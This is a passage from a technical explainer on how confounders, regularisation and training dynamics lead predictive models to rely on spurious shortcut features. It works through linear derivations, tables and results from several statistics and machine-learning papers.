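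| 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| No record | 1.66 | – | 1.18 | 0.85 |

The worked example uses a reliability of 0.8, which Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe as conventionally acceptable for a psychological scale. They put a typical single questionnaire item at about 0.4. So a record of the confounder that most researchers would consider good can still leave a lot for S to explain.

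*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. In the linear example, S gets more weight than the record exactly when the record is noisier than S, because the ratio of their coefficients equals the ratio of their precisions. But S can still get some weight when the record is less noisy. At a reliability of 0.95, the record is five times as precise as S, and S still has a coefficient of 0.30.

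### Larger samples do not help

Westfall and Yarkoni study the same problem as it affects scientists who want to know whether one variable predicts an outcome over and above another. They simulate 120 summer days on which heat leads people both to buy ice cream and to visit swimming pools. Ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it feels, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a correlation of 0.33. When they repeat the simulation 10,000 times, a spurious correlation remains in 92 per cent of runs.

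They also calculate how often a researcher would wrongly conclude that a variable like ice cream sales makes its own contribution, using a test that should be wrong 5 per cent of the time. All else equal, the error rate rises with the sample size. With 30,000 people, fairly weak correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8 for both measures, the error rate is 25 per cent, and it rises to 76 per cent if the reliability is 0.4.

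The coefficient of S in the linear example is 0.74 in the whole population, so it isn't due to chance either, and a larger sample only estimates it more precisely. Westfall and Yarkoni warn about false scientific claims, but a developer who only wants good predictions in the same population could reasonably keep S. Using the coefficient is a mistake only when someone interprets it as an effect of S or applies the model where the correlation has changed.

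### Which inputs reduce the bias and which increase it

In both the hospital and the linear example, adjusting for a noisy record moved the estimated treatment effect towards the truth without passing it. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions for a treatment with two values:

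- The errors in the record depend only on the true confounder, and not on the treatment or outcome.
- A higher value of the confounder never makes treatment less likely and never lowers the expected outcome. (Either direction may be reversed.)
- Higher recorded values go with higher true values in a sense that they define precisely.

Many common kinds of imperfect data can meet these conditions. For example, a data provider may group ages or incomes into ranges, or add random noise to protect privacy, as the US Census Bureau did in 2020. Earlier researchers had found cases where splitting a confounder into two categories did not reduce the bias, and Zhang and Lee show that the second condition fails in all of them. It also fails in the example with T = C², where the treatment rises as C moves away from zero in either direction.

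Adjusting for a noisy measurement of a confounder sometimes removes the bias completely. Nab and colleagues discuss a study of zidovudine, an HIV drug, in which patients' past counts of CD4 immune cells confound the comparison. Laboratories measure these counts with error, but the doctor who decides on treatment sees only the measured count. The backdoor path between treatment T and outcome Y is therefore T ← C* ← C → Y, where C is the true count and C* is the measured count, and conditioning on C* blocks it. In their contrasting example, influenza vaccination in elderly people, a doctor can see how frail a patient is but the database contains only a proxy, so conditioning on the proxy leaves the backdoor path open.

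A predictor can still absorb S even when the record is enough to estimate the treatment effect. Suppose that T in the linear example depends on C* instead of C. T then adds no information about C beyond what C* provides, so its coefficient is exactly 1, the correct treatment effect. But the path from S to Y through C is still open. The population average, C* and S together estimate C with a total precision of 9, so C* and S each get a coefficient of 2 × 4/9 = 0.89, even though S has no effect on Y. Including S lowers the excess error from 0.80 to 0.44.

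Other inputs make the treatment coefficient worse. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a formula for the size of omitted variable bias that helps to explain why. If T is the only input, it can be written as

$$\text{bias}^2 = \rho^2 \times \frac{R_T^2}{1-R_T^2} \times \frac{R_Y^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

where R²_T is the share of the treatment's variance that the confounder explains, and R²_Y is the share it explains of the variance in the outcome that remains once T is known. The factor ρ is a correlation that measures how systematically the confounder's influences on treatment and outcome go together. It is zero in the example with T = C², and its square is 1 in the linear example. There the formula gives 0.64/0.36 × 1.44 = 2.56, whose square root is 1.6, the difference between 2.6 and 1.

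The model's other inputs limit the bias more as they explain more of the outcome, but they inflate it as they explain more of the treatment, because less variation in treatment is left to estimate its effect from. Zhang and Lee mention a related 2017 result by Ding and colleagues that adjusting for an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the treatment, can amplify bias.

Suppose half of the noise in T comes from the prescribing doctor's habits, H, which have variance 0.18 and are unrelated to the patient's severity. A model that receives both T and H can subtract H from T, and T − H predicts C better than T alone. The coefficient of T rises from 2.6 to 2.95, H gets a coefficient of −1.95, and the excess error falls from 1.44 to 0.88. Minimizing training error therefore moves the treatment coefficient further from 1 and leads the model to use a feature that is independent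 of the confounder in the population. Treatment is a collider on the path H → T ← C → Y, so including T as an input opens that path.

### A simulation with images

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested their theorem on synthetic images of 20 by 60 pixels, each containing three strips with brightness between 0 and 1. For each image, they drew a confounder C at random between 0 and 1. In the default setting, the brightness values of the left and middle strips are each the average of C and its own independent random number, while the brightness of the right strip is purely random. The outcome is the sum of the middle strip's brightness, the right strip's brightness, β times C, and normal noise with variance 1. The left strip corresponds to S because its brightness carries information about C but does not affect the outcome.

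They trained a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, to predict the outcome from the image alone. For each setting they fitted 50 networks, each on newly drawn data, with sample sizes from 400 to 25,600. They then compared the networks' estimates for 800 test images with the images' true effects. Fitting many networks let them separate the error into variance, which is how much the 50 networks differ from one another, and bias, which is how far their average is from the true effect.

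The variance shrank as the samples grew, but the bias remained, and it was larger for larger β. When they included the confounder as a separate term and fitted the model by their own method, the bias shrank towards zero at a rate that did not depend on β. They found the same contrast for yes-or-no outcomes, where the effects add on the log-odds scale.

The theorem also predicts the size of the bias. If a network can recover the brightness of each strip exactly, the design implies that the image accounts for 70 per cent of the variance of C. The squared bias should then approach 0.7β²/12, or about 0.058β², so doubling the confounder's effect should quadruple the squared bias. At β = 1, the squared bias is nearly half the variance of the image's true effect, which is 0.125.

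Pfeuffer and colleagues also gave the model a record of the confounder C mixed with noise, (1 − a)C + a × noise, and increased a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The bias kept falling as the samples grew when the record was exact, but levelled off when it was noisy. More noise made the bias level off at a higher value, and at a = 1 it matched the bias of a network given no record of the confounder.

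## Why including the confounder as an input is not enough

Suppose the hospital's clerks stop making mistakes, so the model receives the dose and every patient's true severity. The best predictor for the whole population then gives the ward no weight. But a developer has only a sample, and usually fits it with a penalty or a very flexible model. The fitted model can then assign part of severity's effect to the dose or the ward, even though severity is an input.

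### How a penalty moves the confounder's effect

*Regularization and Confounding in Linear Regression for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term regularisation-induced confounding for what can happen when a penalty shrinks the confounder's coefficient. Because the treatment and confounder vary together, the model can recover most of the lost fit by enlarging the treatment's coefficient.

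A linear model shows how large the effect is. Let the outcome be Y = τT + βC + noise, and let the model predict aT + bC. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients. An analyst who cares about the effect of T would leave its coefficient free and penalise only b, choosing a and b to minimise

$$\sum_i (Y_i - aT_i - bC_i)^2 + \lambda b^2$$

Suppose that T and C have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r in a sample of n patients. Setting the two derivatives to zero and averaging over the noise in Y gives

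$$(a-\tau) + r(b-\beta) = 0$$

$$nr(a-\tau) + (n+\lambda)(b-\beta) = -\lambda\beta$$

By the first equation, if b falls short of β, a exceeds τ by r times the shortfall. Substituting this into the second equation gives a shortfall of λβ/(λ + n(1 − r²)), so

$$\text{bias}(a) = r\beta \times \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n(1-r^2)}$$

The factor rβ is the omitted variable bias, and the fraction is the share of it that remains when the model includes C but penalises its coefficient. The share is 0 without a penalty and approaches 1 as the penalty grows, since shrinking C's coefficient to zero is the same as leaving C out. The term n(1 − r²) is the variation in C that T does not account for, which is the only information in the data that distinguishes C from T.

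The bias therefore has the same sign as the omitted variable bias. The 2016 paper and its successor, *Bayesian Regression Tree Models for Causal Inference* (Hahn, Murray and Carvalho, 2017), both put a minus sign in front of the formula for many confounders. This appears to be a mistake, because the general ridge formula that the 2017 paper starts from gives a plus sign, and the 2016 simulations, where the confounding is positive, show a positive bias.

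The table below uses τ = 1, β = 2, n = 100 and λ = 4. The last two columns give the excess squared error of the predictions, excluding random estimation error, for patients from the same hospital and for patients from a hospital that assigns doses at random.

| Correlation r | Bias in T's coefficient | Share of omitted variable bias | Excess error, same hospital | Excess error, random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
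| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 10% | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 29% | 0.033 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 67% | 0.035 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 100% | 0 | 8.0 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the model estimates the effect of the dose at more than twice its true size, but its predictions in the same hospital are hardly worse. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out patients from that hospital would have little reason to suspect a problem. When doses are assigned at random, the excess error is about a hundred times larger.

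More data reduce this bias, unlike the bias from a badly recorded confounder, but only if the penalty does not grow with the sample. With λ fixed at 4, the bias disappears as n increases. If the developer instead adds a fixed penalty to the average error, λ grows in proportion to n, and the same share of the bias remains at any sample size.

### Weight for a feature that has no effect

The same penalty can make a model use the ward label. To isolate this, leave the treatment out, so that Y = 2C + noise. Give the model the exact confounder C and a non-causal feature S, which equals C plus noise of variance 0.25, and penalise both coefficients equally. With n = 100 and λ = 4, the averaged ridge equations are

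$$104\,w_C + 100\,w_S = 200, \qquad 100\,w_C + 129\,w_S = 200$$

and their solution is w_C = 1.70 and w_S = 0.23. Without the penalty, the weights would be 2 and 0.

S gets weight because a sum of squared coefficients is smaller when the weight is spread across inputs. Shrinking C's coefficient worsens the fit, and a small coefficient on S can make up part of the loss while adding little to the penalty. In this example, the weight on S peaks at 0.62, when λ = 50, and falls under heavier penalties because they shrink all the coefficients.

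The excess error is 0.018 while S tracks C. If S keeps its variance but becomes unrelated to C, the excess error rises to 0.16. The coefficient on S is much smaller than the 0.74 it had when the recorded confounder had a reliability of 0.8, but no improvement in the clerks' accuracy would remove it.

### Is the bias worth having?

Regularisation adds bias but often reduces the total error. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.99. Without a penalty, the estimate of the treatment effect is unbiased but has high variance, giving a mean squared error of 0.50. The penalty cuts the variance to 0.06 but adds bias that depends on the confounder's effect, β. If β is 0.5, the squared bias is 0.11 and the total error falls to 0.17, but if β is 2, the squared bias is 1.75 and the total error rises to 1.81.

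The break-even point is at β ≈ 1.0, so an analyst would need to know the confounder's effect to tell whether the penalty helps. Hahn and colleagues made this argument in 2017, accepting that some bias can reduce the average error but objecting that its size is "not under the analyst's control" because it depends on unknown coefficients. The case for the penalty still holds for someone who only wants predictions in the same population, where held-out error measures what they care about.

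Hahn and colleagues' 2016 simulations show what happens when an analyst doesn't know which control variable is the confounder. One simulation had 1,000 observations of a treatment with a true effect of 0.1, a confounder with the same effect and a correlation of 0.7 with the treatment, and 50 other variables. They placed a shrinkage prior on the coefficients of the control variables. This prior assumes that coefficients are probably small, so it works like a penalty on large ones. The average bias in the estimated treatment effect was 0.048, about two thirds of the 0.07 that would result from omitting the confounder. The 95 per cent intervals were less than half as wide as those from ordinary least squares, but they contained the true effect only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for least squares.

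### Targeted selection

With several confounders, the bias depends on whether the traits that influence treatment are also the ones that influence the outcome. Suppose the confounders are independent with variance 1, and the jth has an effect γ_j on the treatment and β_j on the outcome. The derivation above then generalises to

$$\text{bias}(a) = \sum_j \gamma_j\beta_j \times \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n\left(1-\sum_j \gamma_j^2\right)}$$

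If two confounders each raise the treatment by 0.6 and the outcome by 1, the bias is 0.15 with the earlier n and λ. If one of them instead lowers the outcome by 1, their contributions to the bias cancel.

Doctors tend to create the first of these situations by prescribing according to how they expect a patient to do without treatment, a practice Hahn and colleagues call targeted selection. The chance of treatment then rises or falls steadily with the expected untreated outcome. The treatment column therefore summarises the patient's prognosis, and a penalised model can use the single coefficient on that column in place of many others.

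The 2017 paper shows the problem with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree splits patients into groups by thresholds on single variables and assigns each group a constant. The prior makes deep trees and large constants unlikely.

In the example, the outcome measures heart distress, and patients have two standardised blood-pressure readings. Distress is much higher when the first reading exceeds the second, and doctors mostly give the drug to those patients. The boundary between these patients and the rest is a diagonal line on a plot of the two readings. Trees that split on one reading at a time can only approximate the line with a staircase of many splits, which the prior discourages. A single split on the treatment reproduces much of the same jump in distress.

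Across 200 simulated data sets of 250 patients each, with a true effect of 1, the bias was 0.27 and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect 65 per cent of the time. Hahn and colleagues admit they designed the example to be hard for trees, and that other models might do better on it. But every regularised model penalises some patterns more than others, and an analyst can't tell in advance whether the real prognosis follows a pattern that the model penalises heavily.

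### Repairs for the treatment estimate

The 2016 repair changes what the penalty acts on. It splits the treatment into a part that the confounders predict, γC, and a remainder. The outcome equation then becomes

$$Y = \tau(T-\gamma C) + (\beta+\tau\gamma)C + \text{noise}$$

Multiplying this out gives the original model, so least squares gives the same estimate of τ for both. The estimates differ once there is a penalty on C's coefficient. The remainder T − γC is uncorrelated with C, so the part of C's effect that the penalty removes is not added to the estimate of τ. Hahn and colleagues compare the remainder to a randomised experiment, because it is the variation in dose that severity does not explain. In the simulation with a true effect of 0.1, the rewritten model had a bias of 0.002, and its intervals contained the true effect 96 per cent of the time.

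For nonlinear models, the 2017 paper adds an estimate of the propensity score (the probability of treatment given the confounders) as another input. In a linear model with one confounder, adding this estimate without penalizing it is the same as exempting the confounder from the penalty. With many confounders, the estimate can capture the part of their effect that is correlated with treatment, but the penalty still shrinks the rest. In the heart example, adding the estimate halved the bias to 0.14 and raised coverage to 95 per cent.

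Bayesian causal forests, the paper's full method, also use separate sets of trees for the untreated prognosis and the treatment effect. The prognosis gets 200 trees, which can split on the estimated propensity score, and the treatment effect gets 50 trees with stronger shrinkage. An analyst can therefore assume that the effect varies little between patients without forcing the prognosis to be simple.

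Hahn and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data with five background variables. The figures below are for a nonlinear prognosis and a constant treatment effect of 3. Coverage is the share of 95 per cent intervals that contain the true average effect.

| Method | Error (coverage), n = 250 | Error (coverage), n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.26 (94.5%) | 0.20 (94.5%) |
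| BART with propensity score | 0.54 (78%) | 0.24 (91%) |
| BART | 0.84 (42.5%) | 0.31 (79%) |
| Separate BART models for treated and untreated | 1.48 (3.5%) | 1.11 (3.5%) |
| Penalised linear model with interactions | 1.77 (1.5%) | 1.76 (0.5%) |

Ordinary BART improves a lot when the sample doubles, as expected if the problem is one of estimation. Fitting separate models removes the treatment column but increases the error. The linear model does badly because it has the wrong form. When it can represent the true prognosis, it has the lowest error, 0.14 compared with 0.21 for the causal forest at n = 250.

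In *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis*, Jacobs, van Wieringen and van der Pas (2026) extend the repair to data with very many variables and estimate how treatment effects on survival time vary between patients. They warn that the risk is greatest for weak confounders, which strongly predict treatment but are only weakly associated with the outcome. Methods built for many variables often shrink weak coefficients nearly to zero and leave strong ones alone, so the full omitted variable bias of each weak confounder remains. Each bias is small, because β is small in the ridge formula, but the biases from a hundred weak confounders can add up.

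Jacobs and colleagues keep every variable and use a horseshoe prior, which pulls small values strongly towards zero but hardly affects large ones. They apply it to the constants in the trees and also include an estimated propensity score. The score probably matters more than the prior for this bias, because the naive model in the 2016 simulations already used a close relative of the horseshoe.

The concern also arises in mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into the part that runs through a mediator and the part that does not. In *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Rockwell, Smith and colleagues (2026) cite regularisation-induced confounding as a reason to be careful when using regularised prediction methods to estimate causal contrasts.

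These repairs protect the treatment estimate but don't necessarily stop the predictor from using the shortcut. Suppose age and severity both affect dose and recovery, but their relative influence differs between the two. The propensity score then captures only one combination of age and severity, and the penalty still shrinks the model's estimate of their remaining effect on recovery. A ward label that correlates with severity can pick up some of that remaining effect, so the model may estimate the drug's effect correctly while still using the ward to predict recovery.

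### Concurvity

Leaving the confounder's effect unpenalised does not settle the matter if the rest of the model is very flexible. Suppose a network predicts the outcome from a brain scan X and a separate term for age C, as f(X) + g(C). Each scan in the training sample is different, so a large enough network can give every scan whatever output it likes, including the exact contribution of that person's age. In other words, it can find a function h of the scan and a function k of age with h(X_i) = k(C_i) for every person i in the sample. For any number s, the pair

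$$f(X)-s\,h(X), \qquad g(C)+s\,k(C)$$

then fits the training data exactly as well as f and g do. Statisticians call this concurvity, the nonlinear counterpart of two columns in a regression being copies of each other. The total prediction for each training example is the same for every s, so the training error can settle down while the division between scan and age remains arbitrary.

Testing on held-out data reveals some of these solutions but not all. If the network memorised ages scan by scan, h will be wrong for new people and the predictions will be less accurate. If it learned to estimate age from the brain, h will work on new people too, as long as they come from the same population.

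Pfeuffer and colleagues tested this on their synthetic images with a network of about 21,000 parameters. Training the network and the confounder term together recovered the image's true effect only at the larger sample sizes. Their own method first trains a network on the images alone, then refits only the last layer, together with the confounder's effect. The refit has one coefficient per learned feature, so it has far less flexibility to approximate the confounder.

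The refit also has to use different examples from those that trained the features, because features already adapted to an example's outcome give a biased fit on it. The researchers therefore use cross-fitting, in which they train the features on one half of the data and refit on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. In the refit, they penalise the image features but not the confounder. This is safer for their purpose because penalising the confounder could push its effect into the image features.

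They also tried the method on predicting heavy drinking from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They resampled the training data so that age and drinking were strongly related, then tested on data where they were not. The chance that a model ranked a random heavy drinker above a random other person fell from about 0.70 with balanced training data to about 0.62 with confounded data. Adding age to the model recovered most of the loss, but only when they learned the features and refit the model on separate data. Without that separation, the shortcut still hurt performance even though the model had each person's age.

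Even with cross-fitting, the estimated image effect converged more slowly as Pfeuffer and colleagues made the left strip of their images follow the confounder more closely. When the strip encoded the confounder perfectly, the estimate did not converge at all.

### When nothing in the data separates them

Without overlap, there may be no data to separate the effects of treatment and confounder. In the last row of the ridge table, for example, T and C are identical in the training data, so every model with coefficients 1 + b on T and 2 − b on C makes the same predictions. Even a tiny penalty on C alone gives coefficients of 3 and 0, while the same penalty on both gives roughly 1.5 each. The penalty alone determines this split, and a propensity score cannot help, because no two patients have the same severity but different doses.

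The same problem can arise between the confounder and the shortcut. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* proves this for video and sound. In the paper's model, an event such as a cup hitting the floor causes the sound, while the event's colouring affects only the picture. The event corresponds to C, the colouring to S and the sound to Y, and the source's distance, which affects loudness, can stand in for T. Confounding is perfect if each event always has its own colour in training, or if each level of severity always has its own ward.

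Write this as S = π(C), where π is a one-to-one function, and let μ(T, C) = E[Y | T, C]. Since S has no effect on the outcome, two predictors are of interest:

$$f_{\text{causal}} = \mu(T, C), \qquad f_{\text{shortcut}} = \mu(T, \pi^{-1}(S))$$

The shortcut predictor looks at the ward, works out which severity goes with it, and predicts accordingly. As in the earlier derivation for standard training, the expected squared error of any predictor f that receives T, C and S splits into two parts:

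$$E[(Y-f)^2] = E[(f-\mu(T,C))^2] + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid T,C,S)]$$

Only the first part depends on f, and the causal predictor makes it zero, so that predictor has the lowest possible error. In training, π⁻¹(S) always equals C, so the shortcut predictor gives every patient the same output as the causal predictor and has the same error. Any weighted average of the two does too, so training error cannot be used to tell these predictors apart.

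Now suppose a hospital has the same mix of patients and the same number of beds on each ward, but assigns wards independently of severity and dose. The severity that the shortcut predictor infers is then C′, which has the same distribution as C but is unrelated to it. The excess error is

$$E[(\mu(T,C')-\mu(T,C))^2]$$

which is above zero if severity affects the outcome. With a confounder of variance 1 and an effect of 2, it equals 8. A model that got the effect of T right but ignored both severity and ward would have an excess error of only 4, so in this hospital it is better to know nothing about severity than to infer it from the ward. (*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* equates the excess with the variance that the event explains, but two independent draws have a mean squared difference of twice their variance.)

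A larger model does not help, since the two predictors give the same output on every possible training example. When the researchers increased their network from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters, its error on data from the training distribution stayed near zero, but its error on data where colour no longer followed the event rose from 0.173 to 0.184.

Overlap can also fail for only some cases. When the researchers tied colour to the event for four of eight events and left it random for the other four, the median error after the change was 0.049 for the tied events and 0.0012 for the random ones. A hospital that always sends its most severe cases to the same ward, but not its other patients, would have the same problem for only the severe cases.

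In principle, a few exceptions are enough to break the tie, because the shortcut predictor gets them wrong. In the experiments, longer training with exceptions made the network rely more on the event, whereas longer training under perfect confounding made it rely more on the colour.

Under the proposition, a trained model can be the shortcut predictor but need not be. The researchers kept the confounding perfect and varied how strongly the video signalled the event. The network's error after the change was 263 times its error in training conditions with the weakest signal and 2.7 times with the strongest, even though the training data did not favor using the event any more than before.

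## Why training can prefer the shortcut to a perfect feature

In principle, a few exceptions to perfect confounding are enough to separate severity from the ward during training. Suppose nine in ten patients are on the expected ward, the model receives everyone's exact severity, and severity alone determines who recovers. The best predictor then uses only severity and makes no errors. Yet models trained on data like these often rely on the shortcut, even without an added penalty, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

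### A linear classifier that fails

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the problem with a linear model. Their label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has 300 input columns:

$$X = (10\,S,\; C,\; \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{298})$$

The stable feature C, which represents exact severity, always equals Y. The shortcut S equals Y in 90 per cent of the training examples and −Y in the rest. The other columns are independent normal noise. Multiplying S by 10 makes the model learn it faster, which is consistent with earlier findings that networks usually learn shortcuts first.

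The researchers trained the model on 1,000 examples by gradient descent on the log-loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the label times the model's output. The margin is positive when the classification is correct, and it grows as the output moves further in the right direction. A model that used only C would classify every example correctly, and increasing C's weight would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

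The trained model reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On test data where S equals Y only 10 per cent of the time, its accuracy was under 40 per cent, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

The model correctly classified about 90 per cent of test examples whose shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent of the others. Since it had classified all the training exceptions correctly, it must have fitted them using their noise columns, which don't help with new examples. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 similar examples also scored below 40 per cent on the reversed data.

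### Small weights and large margins

When some linear model classifies every training example correctly, the weights never converge, because the log-loss keeps falling as margins grow. Their direction does converge. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on machine-learning research methods, later work extended this result to a class of deep networks and found that margins in image classifiers kept growing after the training error had reached zero.

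We then ask which features achieve a margin of 1 with the smallest weights. Using C alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut is scaled by B = 10, so a weight of 1/B achieves the margin on every example where the shortcut agrees with the label, and adds only 0.01 to the sum. The same weight gives the exceptions a margin of −1, which the noise columns have to raise by 2.

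Suppose there are k exceptions and d columns, and set the noise weights to γ times the sum of Y_i δ_i over the exceptions. Each exception's noise overlaps with itself by about d, so its margin rises by about γd. For other examples the overlap is random and averages zero. Setting γ = 2/d therefore gives the exceptions the margin they need, and the total sum of squares is roughly

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

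With 30 exceptions and 3,000 columns, this is 0.05. Random overlaps increase this value, but it stays well below the 1 needed for the stable feature alone.

Puli and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For a large enough sample of n examples, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature (B·w_S > w_C), with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if three conditions hold:

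- There are fewer than n/10 exceptions. Otherwise, memorising every example could be as cheap as using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions.
- The number of columns d is at least c₁ k log(3n), where c₁ is a constant. This makes the exceptions easy to memorise.
- The scale B is above c₂√(d/k), where c₂ is another constant. This keeps the shortcut's own weight small.

Such a classifier is right at most half the time on new exceptions.

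In this construction, a model can prefer the shortcut even when it has fewer parameters than training examples. The noise only has to fit the exceptions, so d must be large compared with k, not with n. Puli and colleagues conclude that the result can hold when d is any fixed fraction of n, as long as exceptions are rare enough. Their model had 300 parameters and 1,000 examples. Many researchers had blamed shortcut learning on overparameterisation, where a model has more parameters than training examples and can memorise all of them.

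However, the theorem does not cover that model, because the constant c₁ in its proof is about 5.6 million. With fewer columns than examples, the guarantee applies only to datasets of more than 100 million examples, of which only about one in 100 million can be an exception. The experiment had about 100 exceptions and 300 columns. At that size, the quantity being minimised would be about 1.3 for the construction above, which is more than for C alone. This does not rule out the failure at smaller sizes, since constants in proofs of this kind are often far larger than necessary and the actual solution can mix all three kinds of column. The proof establishes that maximising margins can produce this failure, but the evidence that it happens at ordinary sample sizes is experimental.

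### Losses that control the margin

A model that uses only the perfect feature, C, gives every example the same margin. A model that uses the shortcut gives a smaller margin to examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label, unless it uses noise features to make up the difference. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are more examples than input features, the only linear classifier with the same positive margin on every example is one that uses only C.

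Margin-control losses fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise again. The simplest adds λf(X)² to the log-loss, where f(X) is the model's output. Another shrinks large margins before computing the log-loss, so that the loss is lowest at a moderate margin. On the linear data, these losses brought accuracy on the reversed test set to 100 per cent or close to it.

The researchers also tested four such losses on three standard datasets: Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird; CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour; and CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and shortcut. Just Train Twice is an existing method that trains one model, then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Developers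 can tune all these methods with or without labels that identify the groups in the validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, tuned with group labels | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned with group labels | 71.7% | 75.2% | 69.9% |
| Margin control, tuned with group labels | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Standard, tuned without | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
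| Just Train Twice, tuned without | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Margin control, tuned without | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat standard training on every dataset, although each figure averages only two runs. The results support margin control as a remedy more strongly than they support the max-margin explanation, because a penalty on outputs also changes other aspects of training.

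Results from standard training on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both stop the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also reports a benefit from large learning rates. It analyses an idealised network with separate parts for core and shortcut features, and connects the benefit to misclassified exceptions, whose gradients are concentrated on the shortcut part. Weight decay does not reliably fix the problem. On the linear data, a tiny penalty on squared weights raised test accuracy to about 50 per cent, but larger penalties made it worse, because relying on C requires a larger weight than relying on the scaled shortcut.

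### Predictivity and availability

The factor of 10 matters because it makes the shortcut easier to use without making it more informative. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies these two properties separately. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

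Each example starts with two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number is normally distributed around +μ or −μ depending on the label, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. A larger μ separates the classes more, which raises predictivity. Both numbers are then embedded in a 100-dimensional input. Two operations change a feature's availability. Amplification multiplies the feature's contribution by a constant, and nesting passes the feature through layers of a random nonlinear network, so a model has to undo the transformation to recover it.

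In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's predictivity was no higher. The two were correlated within each class, so even the best classifier could make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards it. In images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, where availability was the size of each shape, a standard image network also relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the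 label less well.

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The difference probably lies in the data. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, so the log-loss has a finite minimum and training does not keep enlarging the margins. Their simplest inputs also have no independent noise columns that a model could use to memorise exceptions. A linear model can then cancel the amplification by giving the shortcut a proportionally smaller weight.

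Hermann and colleagues analyse nonlinear networks using the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In a linear network, availability does not affect which feature matters more. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the feature with the larger aμ matters more, where a is its amplification. High availability can therefore outweigh low predictivity. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

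Their test on Waterbirds used a nearly perfect core feature, rather than one that is right 90 per cent of the time. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background did not match fell much further than it would for the best classifier. Removing patches or colour from the background, or enlarging the bird, improved accuracy on these images.

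### Simplicity bias

A feature's availability also depends on how complicated a function the model has to learn to use it. Networks tend to learn simple functions of their inputs before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this bias can lead a network to rely on a shortcut even when another rule determines the label exactly.

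Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. This rule, called exclusive-or (XOR), is always right, but neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining values are random.

A two-layer network learns from these data in two phases. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially almost from the start because the shortcut correlates with the label by itself, whereas the network has to combine two values to benefit from the XOR rule. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, their gradients become small, and the network makes little further progress on the XOR rule.

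LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions become rare fast enough as d grows (λ much smaller than 1/log d), accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions. This happens even with enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. Memorised noise explained the linear classifier's behaviour, but it cannot explain this result because training uses new examples at every step.

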